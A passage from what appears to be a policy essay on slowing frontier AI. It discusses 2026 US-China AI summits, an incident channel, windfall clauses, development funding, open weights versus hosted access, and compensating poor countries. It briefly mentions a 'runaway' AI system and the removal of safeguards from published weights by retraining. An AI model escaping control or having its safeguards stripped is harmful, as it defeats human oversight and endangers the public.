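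The companies have shown little sign of slowing down since then. Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI soon roughly equalled it. These releases do not break Amodei's promise, since he had said that progress would still seem fast, but outsiders cannot tell whether either company released its model later than it otherwise would have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November follow-up, turned to principles for legislation, which would bind his competitors as well.

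### The American and Chinese governments

The US and Chinese governments did more in the autumn of 2026 than their public positions suggested. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of what both agreed to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

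Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

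None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. At the same meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but he also gives up less than Trump would, because a country that is behind loses little by asking the leading country to be careful.

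The United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this threatened the improvement in relations. Chip controls slow one country's progress without its consent. They could give American developers more time for safety work, but they also give China a reason to build its own chips and to distrust proposals for a joint slowdown.

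The incident channel is probably the most useful of these measures, because a quick call could stop Chinese officials from mistaking a runaway American system for an attack. But the channel would do nothing about the commitment problem. Goertzel could not see where trust between rivals would come from, and a few months of meetings have not yet built it.

### Sharing the money

Sharing gains with a rival could make restraint easier. If the loser in Roussel and colleagues' game received 30% of what the winner got, two equal countries could agree to pause once the cost of catastrophe reached 0.8, half the earlier threshold. In the RAND example, handing over 2.5 of the winner's 10 would be enough to discourage racing against a slow rival, since racing would then gain a country only 0.75, less than the cost of 1. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when nobody could force it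 to.

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains more widely is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put forward in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Signing early should be easy, because a company gives up nothing unless it makes unprecedented profits.

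Suppose a company promised to give away 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion). If it made a profit of $2.1 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, enough to give each of the 700 million or so people in low-income countries about $290 a year. If it made $1 trillion, it would owe nothing. The gains from AI might also be spread among many companies or go to customers through lower prices, in which case no company would reach the threshold.

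Another weakness is that a windfall clause might pay nothing until the worst of the job losses was over. Companies can also change their commitments. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent, but in 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of its shares instead.

Governments have promised more than they have funded. The United Nations General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one that July on helping poorer countries build skills and infrastructure, but neither committed any money. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a series of government discussions, which help countries share knowledge but don't provide funding.

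The summits produced larger funding pledges and proposals. In Paris in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies pledged $400 million to Current AI, a body that supports AI in the public interest, toward a goal of $2.5 billion. Two months later, a summit in Kigali announced a target of $60 billion for an African AI fund, to come from governments, companies and donors. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion to provide developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. If fully funded, his proposal would amount to a one-time sum of about $4 per person in low-income countries.

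India offers a clearer example of capacity that people can use. By late 2025, its government had arranged for Indian researchers and start-ups to rent time on about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of under a dollar an hour. But India paid for this itself, which Malawi could not do on a similar scale. Free chatbots and downloadable models have probably helped the poorest countries more than any summit pledge has.

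### Lending the use of a model

Sharing AI can also spread the ability to do harm. If a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A system that could help a laboratory in Nairobi develop a vaccine might also help someone else develop a pathogen. If 50 governments each received a copy, thieves would also have 50 places to steal it from.

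The usual reply is that people can use a model without having a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet, so it can refuse dangerous ones, watch for misuse and fix faults for everyone at once. Richer countries could pay for access in poorer ones, or reserve some computing time for hospitals, schools and universities there.

This reduces the danger but makes users dependent on the provider. A clinic that relies on an American model loses it if the company raises its prices, the connection fails or the two governments quarrel. The company might also see the clinic's patient records. Running the service from several countries, under contracts that no single government could cancel, would reduce the political risk. Publishing weights still makes sense for smaller models whose abilities are already widespread, such as the text-message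 tutor in Ghana, because the benefit is clear and the added danger is slight.

Models that are recent but no longer the best are harder cases. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications, but somebody would have to decide which ones qualify. A model that seemed harmless at release may turn out dangerous once users connect it to better tools. Testing a system for a year before sharing it would catch some of these problems, but poor countries would then always be at least a year behind.

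Spreading existing AI could even speed up frontier development. If 100 million more people paid $20 a month, developers would earn an extra $24 billion a year, which they could spend on larger models, and many of the chips that served those customers could also train new systems. Spreading existing AI is therefore a dependable way to slow the frontier only if something else, such as a limit on training, stops developers from spending the money on building more advanced systems faster.

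### What poor countries would want for waiting

Low-income countries' consent to a slowdown matters, even though they could not stop the United States or China from building superhuman AI and few could host a rival project. Imposing a slowdown on them would increase the North-South tension that the poverty argument predicts, and their governments could reasonably ask why they should wait longer for cures because rich countries had built something dangerous.

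Middle-income countries have more power over whether an agreement works. Malaysia and India have large data centres and could attract developers who wanted to escape the limits. So negotiators would be tempted to spend most of the money on countries like these, and the people with the strongest claim to compensation might get the least.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, and an AI bargain would also have to make up for lost income. Better access to chatbots could help teachers and nurses who still have jobs and internet access, but it would not replace the wages of a call-centre worker who lost their job to a chatbot, or help people who are offline.

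Paying everyone in low-income countries $10 a month, as considered earlier, would cost $84 billion a year. The total would be about $250 billion for a three-year transition and $1.3 trillion for a fifteen-year one. Rich countries could afford either, but over fifteen years the payments would have to continue through at least three American presidential elections and every budget in between. Donors could avoid that problem by paying in advance. A fund that earned 3% a year after inflation would need about $1 trillion at the start to cover fifteen years of payments.

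A government that received money on that scale, under rules that prevented donors from withdrawing it, might well accept slower progress at the frontier. The $3 billion that Guterres requested is about 0.3% of that sum. For a three-year transition, the gap is smaller but still very large. A poor country offered only better access to existing AI would be giving up a possible early end to its hardship for tools that many of its people could not use.
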